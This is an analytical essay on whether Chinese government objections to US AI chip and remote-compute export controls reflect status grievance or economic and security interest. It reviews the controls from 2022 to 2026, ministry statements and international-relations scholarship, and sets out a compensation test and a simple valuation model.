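# Telling status grievance apart from economic and security interest in objections to AI controls

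## AI controls and how foreign governments object to them

AI controls are government limits on access to the chips, chipmaking tools and computing power that advanced AI requires, together with proposed limits on AI development itself. The United States has imposed far-reaching controls since October 2022, mainly on China, and the Chinese government regularly protests against them. Part of the protest is about losses, since Chinese firms cannot buy the hardware they want and industries that depend on it grow more slowly. Part of it may be about rank, since the controls let some states buy freely and make others ask permission. A status grievance is an objection to inferior rank or treatment that full compensation would not remove. A material interest is a stake in income, industry or security. The two call for different responses from the government that imposes the controls, but officials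 can express both in the same words.

### What an AI chip does and why access matters

Current AI models are neural networks, essentially very large tables of numbers. Running one means multiplying and adding those numbers trillions of times. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip in which the American company Nvidia leads, does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. A GPU's usefulness for AI also depends on high-bandwidth memory, which delivers numbers fast enough to keep the processor busy, and on the links that let thousands of chips work on one model together. Developers need these chips to train a model, which sets its numbers, and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference.

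A country needs a continuing supply of new AI chips to keep up with the leaders. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and now equals that of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies that stop buying new generations of chips therefore drop out of the leading group, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

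The same hardware serves military and commercial systems. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the American controls as an attempt, on national security grounds, to slow the development of both in potential adversary countries.

### The controls from October 2022 to November 2026

Before 2022, Washington mostly aimed its export controls at individual firms. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts how the first Trump administration put companies such as Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that can receive controlled American goods only under licence. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, targeted China as a whole, restricting its access to advanced chips, the machines that make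 them, and supercomputer parts. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called this the most expansive export control action in decades. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had explained that the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead but now wanted as large a lead as possible. The policy was thus about relative position from the start, which is one reason it is so hard to separate complaints about loss from complaints about rank in the replies to it.

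Over the next two years, BIS tightened its controls as Nvidia designed new chips to comply with them. After the ban on its A100 and H100, Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS closed that loophole with new measures of a chip's total performance and its performance relative to its size. Nvidia then released the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory, and in 2024 BIS put high-bandwidth memory under control as well. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a parallel sequence in which Washington blocked first the chips, then the tools that make them, then the components of those tools.

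In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the system to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule ranked states very plainly, in three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy without a licence, most other states faced a ceiling on their total computing power, and licences for China, Russia and North Korea would be refused by default. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Washington later licensed sales of the H20 and then of the stronger H200 to China in return for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines the legal basis for this arrangement.

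The controls still left a wide gap. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* that a Chinese firm that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them by the hour in Thailand or Malaysia. In May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that chips for a company with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever that company operates. The guidance did not cover the use of computers owned by others. BIS filed a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

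*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that requires an exporter to obtain a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced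 chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers, and removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

### Controls from outside and proposals to join

All these measures are compute controls, which restrict chips, chipmaking tools and the remote use of computing power. One government imposes them. The other governments affected have no vote, but they can protest, retaliate or try to get around the controls.

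A restraint proposal asks states to slow, cap or jointly regulate the development of advanced AI, and a state that dislikes the terms can decline. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a borderline case, the Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement, which borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give states access to advanced chips in exchange for verifiable assurances. The paper acknowledges that China might see this as antagonistic, but argues that the existing controls offer no comparable way to regain access to the chips.

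China's grounds for objecting to compute controls differ from its grounds for objecting to a restraint agreement. Compute controls deny China goods that its companies want to use now, while a restraint agreement would require it to give up systems it has not yet built and probably to admit inspectors. Status could matter in both cases, but in a negotiation it would depend on who drafts the terms and whether they freeze an American lead. Evidence about objections to one therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

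### What the Chinese ministries said on 17 November 2026

Two Chinese ministries responded to the remote-access rule the day after its release. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued a written answer, which Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) gives in English. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question at the daily briefing, and Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026) reports his answer. Their statements contain four kinds of claim, though some phrases fit these categories less neatly than others.

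| Kind of claim | Commerce ministry | Foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | Interference in firms' normal trade; unstable chip supply chains; "development interests" | Unstable supply chains; suppression of high-tech industries |
| Security | "Security" as one of the interests China will defend | No claim about China's own security |
| Legal right or broken promise | Abuse of export controls; damage to market rules and the trade order; departure from the two leaders' consensus; "sovereignty" | "Long-arm jurisdiction"; abuse of export controls; firms' legitimate rights; departure from common understandings |
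| Unequal treatment | Nothing explicit | Nothing explicit; "economic coercion" comes nearest |

Both texts consist almost entirely of economic and legal complaints. The ministries mention security mostly to accuse Washington of stretching the concept too far, and neither mentions any military use that China might lose. This omission is only weak evidence that China has no military interest in the chips, because a government that says they are for ordinary commerce would be unlikely to announce a military need for them.

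The phrase "economic coercion" is hard to classify as a complaint about either status or material interests. It means using pressure to force another party to act, and a government might resent that pressure because it is expensive to resist or because equals do not treat each other that way. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is a term from American court procedure for reaching parties outside the court's territory. Chinese officials use it for American rules that bind firms abroad, and it describes the November rule well enough even if status plays no part in the objection.

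The sharper adverbs in the English texts also deserve little weight, because the difference between them comes from the translators. One text has Washington interfering "arbitrarily" and the other "wantonly", but in Chinese both ministries used the same four characters, 横加干涉, as 每经网's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) and 第一财经's *外交部：美国横加干涉中国同其他国家开展正常贸易与科技合作，是典型的经济胁迫* (2026) show.

A greater difficulty is that much of the language is stock. Wang (2023), in *China opposes US' limits to its semiconductors*, reported that in December 2023 a spokesman for China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) accused Washington of overstretching national security, making wanton use of export controls, undermining market rules and threatening supply chains. MOFCOM repeated parts of this list in October 2025, in response to new additions to the Entity List, and in April 2026, in response to a set of bills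 in Congress. Its November 2026 reply to the new rule contains nearly the same list. A complaint that hardly changes from one measure to the next is weak evidence of how much a given measure harms China. Departures from the formula are more informative. In November 2026, the departure was an objection to American interference in China's trade with other countries, which is what the new rule affects.

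### Discrimination, hegemony and humiliation

Neither reply of 17 November contains the word "discriminatory", but Chinese officials had used it before. Five days earlier, another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "discriminatory lists of various kinds" in an answer about a Chinese university's reported purchase of H200 chips (Global Times, *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions*, 2026). In June, the commerce ministry urged Washington to "stop discriminatory measures against China" (Yan, *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains*, 2026).

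An objection to "discrimination" can be about economic interest as well as standing, because in trade law the word means worse terms for one country's firms or goods than for another's. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) used it in that sense in 2025, when it opened an "anti-discrimination investigation" into American chip measures, cited three articles of China's Foreign Trade Law, and invited affected companies to take part. Its announcement tied the unequal treatment directly to harm to China's development interests, so the complaint about inequality was also a complaint about economic loss.

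The official statement closest to a complaint about status comes from a different dispute. In July 2026 American officials threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies over distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) replied on 27 July, accusing Washington of "AI hegemonism", double standards and a "hegemonic mindset". It said that some Chinese models already led in certain capabilities and that innovation "is not the preserve of any single party". Here the ministry is largely demanding Washington's recognition that Chinese firms achieved their results themselves. But it made its threat to retaliate conditional on "substantive harm to China's interests", so by its own wording an insult alone would not lead to retaliation.

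Chinese politics has a much stronger vocabulary for describing injured national standing. The "century of humiliation" is the usual name for the period from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. In those years foreign powers repeatedly defeated China, took territory, and imposed treaties that fixed its tariffs and exempted their citizens from its courts. Schools have given the period special emphasis since the patriotic education campaign of the 1990s, and leaders invoke it on major occasions. Xi Jinping did so at the Communist Party's centenary in July 2021, and added that China would never again let foreign forces bully it. Earlier that year, after American and Chinese diplomats argued publicly in Anchorage, the party newspaper *People's Daily* posted a picture of the meeting beside one from 1901, when foreign powers made the Qing government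 sign the punitive Boxer Protocol. In April 2025, at the height of the tariff war, the foreign ministry released a video titled "Never Kneel Down".

Official replies to AI controls seldom mention humiliation or the treaties. None of these seven does: the 2025 investigation, the statements of 4 June and 27 July 2026, the two of 17 November, Mao's answer of 12 November, and another answer Mao gave a day later on chip bills in Congress, which 法治网's *外交部：中方一贯反对滥用出口管制措施，扰乱全球产供链稳定* (2026) reports. Three use some form of the word "discrimination", and one mentions hegemony. The sample is small and hand-picked, and a dry style is to be expected from trade officials, who write partly for lawyers and markets. Still, the video shows that the foreign ministry is willing to use the language of submission in an economic dispute.

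Milder insults appear intermittently. *US curbs on Chinese chips slammed* (Zhong, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the commerce ministry called American guidance against using Huawei's AI chips "unilateral bullying". That September, it applied "bullying" to an ordinary round of Entity List additions. Neither ministry used the word on 17 November 2026, although the remote-access rule closed off a major source of computing power. Xi was due to host President Trump in Shenzhen within days, which may explain the restraint better than any change in how the government felt.

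### Why the motive matters

If the grievance is mainly about status, Washington could lower resistance while giving up little of what it wants. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it described the United States as "the global leader in advanced computing and super intelligence technology". Washington could leave out such sentences, give Beijing notice before publication, and stop defining the affected customers by their place on an arms-embargo list, while still requiring a licence for exactly the same transactions.

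If the grievance is about losses, showing more respect would not help. A Chinese developer that can no longer rent a thousand H100s in Malaysia is no better off under a politely worded rule. Only a higher threshold or more licences would make a difference, and those would release the computing power that the rule is meant to withhold. Mistaking a grievance about status for one about losses could harm Washington more, since it might give up the chips and still face protests.

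## What status grievance, economic interest and security interest mean

A government that objects to AI controls may want to protect its income, its safety or its rank. An economic interest is a stake in income, industrial growth, prices or market share. A security interest is a stake in military strength, in protection from spying or sabotage, or in not depending on a supplier that could cut off access. Together these make up the material interest. A status grievance is a complaint about rank that would remain even if the government were fully compensated for its material losses.

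Economic and security interests often coincide. A Chinese chip factory, for example, earns money and protects the country against an embargo. The two interests conflict when security costs money, as when a ministry tells firms to buy a domestic chip that is slower and more expensive.

A state can care about its relative position for reasons of security as well as status. An army whose software identifies targets more slowly than the enemy's can lose a battle, regardless of how others rank the two armies. Washington's wish for as large a lead as possible therefore gives China a security reason to object, apart from any grievance about status.

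A state cannot give itself status, because status depends on what others think. Paul, Larson and Wohlforth (2014), in *Status in World Politics*, define it as "collective beliefs about a given state's ranking on valued attributes", such as wealth, armed strength, culture and diplomatic influence. They point out that France owed its veto in the United Nations Security Council after the Second World War much more to the existing great powers treating it as one of them than to its material strength.

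Wolf (2019), in *Taking interaction seriously*, objects that a definition based on beliefs about a state's qualities leaves out the worst injuries, which are humiliating acts and relationships. An export licence can create such a relationship, because one government has to ask and the other decides. China might resent having to ask even if foreign opinion of its engineering were as high as ever. A usable definition of status grievance therefore has to cover inferior treatment as well as inferior rank.

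### Reputation, prestige, honour, face and fairness

Several related ideas are easy to confuse with status. The table pairs each term with an invented complaint about chip controls. Its definitions of the first four terms roughly follow *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014).

| Term | Meaning | A complaint of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | A belief about a state's traits or habits, based on its past actions | "If we give way now, they will expect us to give way next time." |
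| Prestige | A shared belief that everyone thinks well of a state | "The world will think our engineers are second-rate." |
| Honour | A code that usually includes keeping one's word and answering wrongs | "We said we would retaliate, so we must." |
| Face | An expectation about how far others will defer | "They announced it in the week of our summit." |
| Fairness | Equal shares, or shares in proportion to what each party contributes | "The same rule should apply to everyone." |

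At a workshop recorded in the US National Academies' *Status, Power, and Reputation* (2018), the political scientist Steven Ward observed that states value reputation mainly for the leverage it gives them, but often pursue status for its own sake. One state's gain in status also tends to be another's loss, whereas two governments can both gain a reputation for keeping their promises.

Prestige differs from status in who controls it. A Chinese company can raise China's prestige without anyone's permission by releasing an excellent model, but other governments have to grant China status, such as a place among the states that write the rules for AI. Face is more fragile than either and easier to protect, because it depends so much on who is watching. Dafoe and colleagues note that a humiliation does much less damage when the people who saw it do not know whether anyone else did.

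Fairness is the hardest motive to tell apart from status, because people will give up money for it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, yet players often refuse unequal splits. An observer who saw a government turn down a profitable but unequal deal might conclude that it cared about rank, when it only wanted equal treatment. *What's Fair in International Politics?* (Powers et al., 2020) adds that fairness can mean either equality or equity, which allows unequal rewards if they match unequal contributions. A Chinese negotiator could invoke equity to ask for more influence than smaller states because China contributes more to AI research, and that request would sound much like a claim to rank.

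### Standing and membership

Paul and colleagues define status as membership of a recognised club, such as the great powers, or standing, which is rank, often within such a club. Most recent scholars have settled on this definition, but in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four leading books, MacDonald and Parent (2021) found that it "conceals critical contradictions between standing and membership". The books disagree about which of the two the word should mainly refer to.

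The difference between membership and standing matters because many states can be members at once, but a state can rise in standing only by passing another. A middle power can become a great power without displacing one, though existing members will resist admitting so many that the title loses its value. Prussia already counted as a great power before it united Germany in 1871. By the end of the century, German leaders wanted at least equality with Britain, and they built a battle fleet to get it. A British assurance that Germany was a great power would not have addressed that aim, because Germany already had that status.

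A state that wants membership needs to be admitted to a group, which for compute controls could mean the partners that can buy chips without a licence, such as the eighteen that the 2025 Diffusion Rule would have placed in its top tier. The United States could admit the state and keep its own position, although existing partners might feel that their membership was worth less. A state that wants standing wants to equal a particular rival, and admission doesn't change the gap between them. To satisfy China's desire for standing, the United States would have to accept a lower relative position, for example by sharing the leadership of an international AI body.

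An offer that satisfies a claim to standing can frustrate a claim to membership, and vice versa. If Washington and Beijing alone set the limits on AI development, China's standing would rise, but India would be excluded from the group that decides. An agreement with twenty equal founders would please India and might disappoint China. An observer who records only that a government "wants status" cannot predict which offer it will accept. If the government wants standing and rejects an offer of membership, the observer may wrongly conclude that it never cared about status.

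### Rank as a set of reserved rights

*Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* (Ward, 2020) ties rank to rights that lower-ranked states do not have, which it calls stratified rights. For example, five states hold a permanent veto in the Security Council, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the same five as nuclear-weapon states. Other governments accommodate a rising state when their actions signal that its claim to such rights is valid, and deny it status when they signal the opposite.

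Compute controls also give states unequal rights, since only some may buy chips without a licence. A Chinese official who thought China's rank entitled it to the same freedom could find the licence requirement degrading even if every application were approved.

Washington can deny China status in this sense without meaning to. Ward lists three broad reasons for denial: anxiety about one's own position, a clash between the claimed right and some interest unrelated to status, and fear that granting the claim would undermine ideas that underpin international or domestic order. The article's main case is the American refusal to treat Japan as an equal in the decades before the Second World War, when Japan also demanded naval equality. The second reason, a clash of interests, fits the chip controls best. Even if American officials' aim in refusing a licence is to keep computing power from the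 Chinese military, the refusal may still signal that China is not among the states trusted with such chips. Politer wording would soften that signal but would be unlikely to remove it.

Recognition can therefore require major concessions. Paul and colleagues give the example of the 2005 nuclear agreement with India, for which the United States had to abandon a strict non-proliferation policy to acknowledge India as a nuclear-armed state. The agreement also shows how hard it is to grant a right without granting something material too. Ward told the National Academies workshop that researchers could not yet say how the United States would accommodate China's ambitions or what the United States might have to give up.

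### Status wanted for itself and status wanted for its uses

States, or the people who run them, may want status because they enjoy having it or because it brings material advantages. Status wanted for its material advantages is called instrumental status. For example, a review in the development magazine D+C reports the political scientist Christina Davis's argument that membership of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, carries prestige that impresses investors as well as the public at home. A finance ministry might want to join for the effect on investors, just as it wants a good credit rating.

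A complaint about losing instrumental status, meaning status valued for the material benefits it brings, is indirectly a material complaint. If a country leaves a high-status club and investors charge it more to borrow, cheaper loans from elsewhere would resolve the complaint. A status grievance in the strict sense concerns status wanted for itself, which scholars call intrinsic status.

It is not clear that high rank brings advantages. Paul and colleagues treat voluntary deference from others as part of what status is, but Ward told the National Academies workshop that there was no evidence to prove the common assumption that high status induces deference. Instrumental motives may still be common, because leaders who believe that rank will bring them advantages will act on that belief whether or not it is true.

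A leader can also take account of the public's wish for status without sharing it, as Beaumont (2025) points out in *Rational Illusions*, a study of British politics during the Boer War. Such a leader wants status as a way to stay in office, while the citizens want it for itself. A foreign government faces much the same practical problem as if the leader did share the wish, since paying for the lost chips would not calm the public.

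### Five hard cases

Suppose a state refuses a good chip after the seller calls it fourth-best, as the American commerce secretary called Nvidia's H20 in 2025. If the state would have bought the same chip at the same price from a seller who kept quiet, the remark made the difference. But a seller who boasts of holding back three better chips also reveals a plan to keep the buyer behind, and the buyer may reasonably fear depending on such a seller. To separate the insult from the information, imagine that the buyer learns of the plan from an intercepted memo that nobody else will ever see. If the buyer still refuses, it has a security interest, but if it now buys the chip, it was probably reacting to the public slight.

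If the state refuses the same chip because it believes the seller could disable it remotely, its objection may have nothing to do with status. It would worry just as much about a chip from a small country that nobody ranks above it. Convincing proof that the chip could not be disabled remotely should end the objection. Money probably would not, because it can't make up for lost safety. An observer who sees that money doesn't settle the objection could mistake it for one about pride.

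A state might demand a "right to develop" advanced AI that it has no plan to build. It may be claiming one of Ward's reserved rights, but it may also have a material interest in the right, since its plans could change or it could trade the right for something else. To rule out material interest, one would have to offer the state everything the right is worth as an option, perhaps guaranteed use of other countries' systems and freedom to leave the agreement if a rival cheats. If the state still insists on the right, it is objecting to inequality if it would accept a ban that binds everyone, or claiming a rank if it wants an exemption denied to most others.

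A small state may object to a discriminatory rule on principle, with no ambition to rise. It has good legal grounds. *Stratificatory differentiation as a constitutive principle of the international system* recounts that the UN Charter rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members, and that a later UN resolution explains that states have equal rights and duties. The government may feel that the rule treats it as less than a full sovereign state, which would be a status grievance about membership in the group of sovereign states. Or it may dislike discrimination in general, which is a matter of fairness. Its reaction to a rule that discriminated in its favour, or only against other states, would help to distinguish the two motives. A government that protested then as well would be defending a principle. Compensation would not satisfy that government either, so an objection that survives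 compensation is not necessarily about status.

The last case is a ministry that wants national champions, large domestic firms that it favours over foreign ones, for both profit and prestige. Richard Ned Lebow writes in *Why Nations Fight* (E-International Relations) that in the real world "multiple motives mix rather than blend". One can ask what the ministry would do if a policy served only one of these motives, without deciding which is its "real" one. If it were offered the same profits from factories that made chips under a foreign brand, its answer would show how much it valued the national name. Either motive might also be enough alone. The ministry would then keep its policy if it were fully compensated for lost profits, and also if the prestige disappeared. The first result would show that prestige was sufficient, but not that profit had been unimportant.

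### The case against the distinction

Many scholars doubt that anyone can separate these motives, and some doubt that it is worth trying. Dafoe and colleagues call the debate over whether leaders want status for its own sake or as a means to other ends "largely futile", because the two motives are deeply intertwined.

Part of their reasoning concerns bargaining. The outcome of many conflicts depends on which side expects the other to back down, and a state that others expect to stand firm can win without a fight. Accepting a low rank now may therefore lead to worse terms later, including in disputes unrelated to chips. On this view, a Chinese diplomat who fights over the wording of a communiqué is protecting China's future income and safety. Material losses can also affect status, since a state that falls behind in computing power becomes weaker and others may respect it less as a result.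 Chip controls would then harm both China's interests and its rank, and it would be artificial to ask which harm the ministry was protesting about.

Even a costly refusal does not show whether a government is motivated by status or by material interest, because a government that gives up money to defend its rank may expect others to defer to it later. Dafoe and colleagues argue that even apparently irrational anger can be useful, since others will hesitate to insult a state that always retaliates, however much retaliating hurts it. Philosophers of recognition have described a similar overlap between status and economic interest within societies. Fraser, in *Rethinking Recognition*, argues that redistribution alone cannot remedy some injustices, but also that culture is intertwined with economic inequality.

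Those who think status matters a great deal face the same difficulty. In the *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* of Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019), Kanti Bajpai reviewed a book in which Ward argued that blocked status ambitions drive some rising powers to attack the international order. Bajpai noted that Ward could not say how much weight to give status relative to other causes. He asked whether China was building aircraft carriers for security or for recognition as a great power, and how rival governments could tell.

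Some evidence suggests that a state's rank does not simply reflect its power. Marina Duque measures status by the network of embassies between states, and a notice of her book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes mismatches between states' resources and the standing that others give them. These mismatches do not settle the point about bargaining, because a rank that exceeds a state's resources could still bring it material benefits.

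### Would the objection survive full compensation?

It is better to distinguish the motives by asking what would end the objection. Two motives can have the same origin and usually appear together, yet respond to different remedies. The compensation test supposes that the controls and the rank they imply stay in place, but the state recovers everything material that it has lost. If the objection would then disappear, it was about material interest. If it would remain, and is directed at inferior rank or treatment, it is a status grievance.

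The word "full" addresses the argument about bargaining, as an invented example shows. A control costs a state $10 billion in sales and growth, and the accompanying loss of rank costs it another $2 billion because other governments then drive harder bargains with it. If the state keeps protesting after a payment of $10 billion, it may only want the remaining $2 billion. If it keeps protesting at $12 billion, something else is bothering it. If it settles at $15 billion, and is not just holding out for more, the extra $3 billion roughly measures how much that other concern matters to it. A state can therefore have a genuine status grievance and still accept money to settle it.

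Money may not always be able to settle a status grievance. The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, because whoever gains more can pay the other to agree. Grolleau, Marciano and Mzoughi (2018), in *How status seeking may prevent Coasean bargaining*, argue that this can fail when people seek status, even if bargaining costs nothing. This might happen with chips. If a government objects to being the party that others pay off, a larger payment will not help.

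The source of the compensation in that example also matters. A payment from Washington could look like charity or an apology, and either would change the two sides' status as well as their finances. A cleaner test is to imagine that a third country starts selling China equally good chips at the same price, in the same quantities and with a reliable guarantee of supply. China would then lose nothing material under the American rule. If its ministries still protested as strongly as before, the material explanation would be doubtful.

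Anger is harder to classify when it serves a material interest. Suppose a leader refuses full compensation out of fury, and such fury has protected the country from insults in the past. The refusal has a material function, but that isn't the leader's reason for refusing, just as people generally eat because they are hungry rather than to stay alive. A calculating leader would accept an offer that also compensated for the loss of deterrence, but the furious leader would still refuse. For the government making the offer, that difference matters more than how the anger arose.

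Dafoe and colleagues are still right that evidence of sacrifice proves little by itself. The test defines what it means for an objection to be about status, but it does not show what any government would do. Nobody has offered China full compensation for the chip controls, so observers must rely on partial and accidental versions of the test.

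## What evidence could show which motive is at work

Scholars usually infer a status motive by elimination. They work out what a government that cared only about wealth and security would have done, observe that the real government did something else, and attribute the difference to status. Beaumont describes this residual method as the usual procedure in research on status in world politics. Applied to AI controls, the argument runs as follows:

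1. A government objects to a control with a certain strength.
2. Its economic and security losses explain only part of that strength.
3. Something else must therefore explain the rest.
4. That something else is status.

An observer has to know every economic and security loss, including those the government hides, to say that these losses explain only part of the objection. Suppose an analyst adds up the lost sales of Chinese cloud companies but does not know that a military laboratory was renting the same computers. The analyst would mistake the government's concern about the laboratory's loss for wounded pride.

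The observer must also rule out other non-material motives, such as fairness, before attributing the rest to status. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, propose another such motive, generalised reciprocity. They argue that when one country closes its market, people in the target country become less willing to trade freely with anyone. They tested this in three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021. Someone who reacts this way may not care about China's rank.

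The residual method works best in extreme cases. Beaumont mentions states that acquire aircraft carriers and then leave them to rust at the docks, which is hard to explain by military need. The method depends on there being no other explanation, and he calls this its "Achilles heel" because somebody may later think of one.

Even a striking case for a status motive can also have a security explanation. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), which discusses Jonathan Renshon's book *Fighting for Status*, Barry O'Neill considers the nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile that Vladimir Putin announced in March 2018. Neither Russia nor the United States can defend itself against the other's existing missiles, so O'Neill concludes that the new weapons probably appealed to Putin for prestige. But a Russian planner who expected American missile defences to improve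 would also want a missile that could avoid them.

The method works less well for AI chips than for rusting carriers, because chips have so many uses that an analyst can hardly list them all. It can also miss a status grievance when material losses are large enough to explain the whole objection, even if the government would have protested just as loudly about its rank alone.

### Behaviour and statements that fit both motives

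Behaviour cannot be used to distinguish between two motives that both predict it. This problem, called observational equivalence, is common in disputes about relative gains. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, and traced the two countries' trade tensions to citizens' growing concern about unequal gains from cooperation. A person who dislikes a deal because the other country gains more may be concerned about either rank or security.

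Officials' own words often leave the same doubt. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned his colleagues that if Russia failed to protect Serbia it would "have to take second place among the Powers". Renshon's book cites this as part of its evidence that Russian leaders saw the crisis mostly as a matter of status. Jack Levy, who introduces the roundtable, and William Mulligan had earlier argued instead that the Russians feared losing their reputation for resolve, and with it influence in the Balkans and a favourable balance of power. Levy notes that Sazonov's report to the tsar the next day hardly mentioned status or honour. Historians have had the Russian records for decades and still disagree, so an outsider with only a ministry's press statements will probably find the motive even harder to identify.

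Governments also have reasons to misstate their motives. A government might present a loss as an insult because an insult rallies the public, while admitting the loss would show the rival that its controls are working. It might also present an insult as a security concern, since trade law makes exceptions for national security but not for insults. Citizens may not notice that the stated motive is false. Yin (2017) argues that as a country grows more powerful, its people spend less effort checking what the state tells them about foreign threats, which makes false claims easier to spread.

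Economic measures can serve a government's image too. In *Performing Panda*, a study of Chinese signals to the United States from 2012 to 2022, Onstad argues that Xi Jinping used economic coercion to build China's reputation as a powerful state, abroad and at home. *Status Dilemmas and Interstate Conflict* (2014), a chapter in *Status in World Politics*, discusses how officials adjust their claims to the audience. Chinese officials can present their country as a great power second to none in one setting and as a poor country that resists being classed as developed in another. Each claim may be useful where officials make it, and neither shows how much they care about rank.

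Even sincere anger can mislead an observer about motive, because it may come from economic damage. Sha (2023), in *The Political Economy of Trade Deliberalization*, found that the trade war increased anti-Americanism and nationalism more in Chinese regions that had depended more on trade with the United States. If economic damage produces national resentment, that resentment may fade when trade recovers. An observer therefore needs cases in which a country's rank changes but its material terms do not, or the reverse.

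### A model with a weight on status

A simple model shows what such cases could reveal. Let V be the value that a government places on a set of terms:

V = E + S + λR

E is the economic gain from the terms, S is the security gain, and R is the recognition they convey, in the form of equal rank or treatment. λ (lambda) is the weight the government gives to status. If λ is 0.5, the government would give up half a point of material gain for one point of recognition. If λ is zero, it does not value recognition for its own sake. Any income or safety that recognition would bring later (instrumental status) counts under E or S.

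The residual method can count unmeasured material loss as status grievance. Suppose a government loses 10 points of material value and 4 points of recognition under a control, and the strength of its objection equals the total value it has lost. The observer measures an objection of 14, subtracts the 10, divides the remaining 4 by the 4 points of recognition, and concludes that λ is 1. Now suppose the true material loss was 14 and the observer counted only 10. The government puts no weight on status, but the calculation still gives a λ of 1.

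A choice between two offers can be more informative. Suppose one offer is worth 8 material points and conveys no recognition, while the other is worth 5 material points and conveys 4 points of recognition. If a government prefers the second, then 5 + 4λ is greater than 8, so λ, the weight it gives to recognition, is greater than 0.75. The observer needs to know only the difference between the offers, not the government's total losses. If the secret laboratory would gain equally from both offers, its gain cancels out.

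An equal-status offer could be very useful evidence because, in principle, it changes only R, which makes the comparison even simpler. In practice it may also change E and S slightly, since a seat on an international body, for example, also brings information and votes.

### Four combinations of access and recognition

Suppose someone could measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly Beijing objects to compute controls under each combination of two concessions, access and recognition. Access means China can buy the chips, and recognition means Washington treats China as an equal in wording and procedure.

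| | No recognition | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| No access | 80 | 70 |
| Access | 40 | 15 |

Access lowers the objection by 40 points (from 80 to 40) if China lacks recognition and by 55 (from 70 to 15) if China already has it. Recognition lowers the objection by 10 points without access and by 25 with access. On average, access lowers it by 47.5 points and recognition by 17.5, so material interest matters more here, though status clearly matters too.

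The two concessions also do more together than separately. If their effects simply added up, granting both would lower the objection by 50 points, to 30. It actually falls to 15, and the extra 15 points are the interaction. The model has no term for this, but one can add it:

V = E + S + λR + γAR

Here A is 1 if China has access and 0 if it does not, and R is also 1 or 0. The size of the interaction is γ (gamma). On the example's scale, λ is 10 and γ is 15.

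Such an interaction could arise if Chinese ministers doubt an offer of equality from a government that still refuses to sell them chips, so that the same words convey less recognition. It could also arise if a government short of computing power worries about the shortage before its rank. The interaction could instead be negative. Experiments on sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money, suggest that adding a material benefit can make some offers more offensive.

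A failed symbolic offer does not show that λ is zero. Suppose Beijing retaliates unless its objection falls below 30. Recognition alone leaves the objection at 70 and access alone leaves it at 40, so Beijing retaliates in both cases. Only the two concessions together prevent retaliation. An observer who saw only the failed symbolic offer might conclude that China does not care about status, even though recognition would prevent retaliation once China had access. Likewise, a failed offer of access does not show that material interest is unimportant.

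The offer might also be the wrong kind, such as membership when the government wants standing. R is then close to zero, so λR is too, however large λ is.

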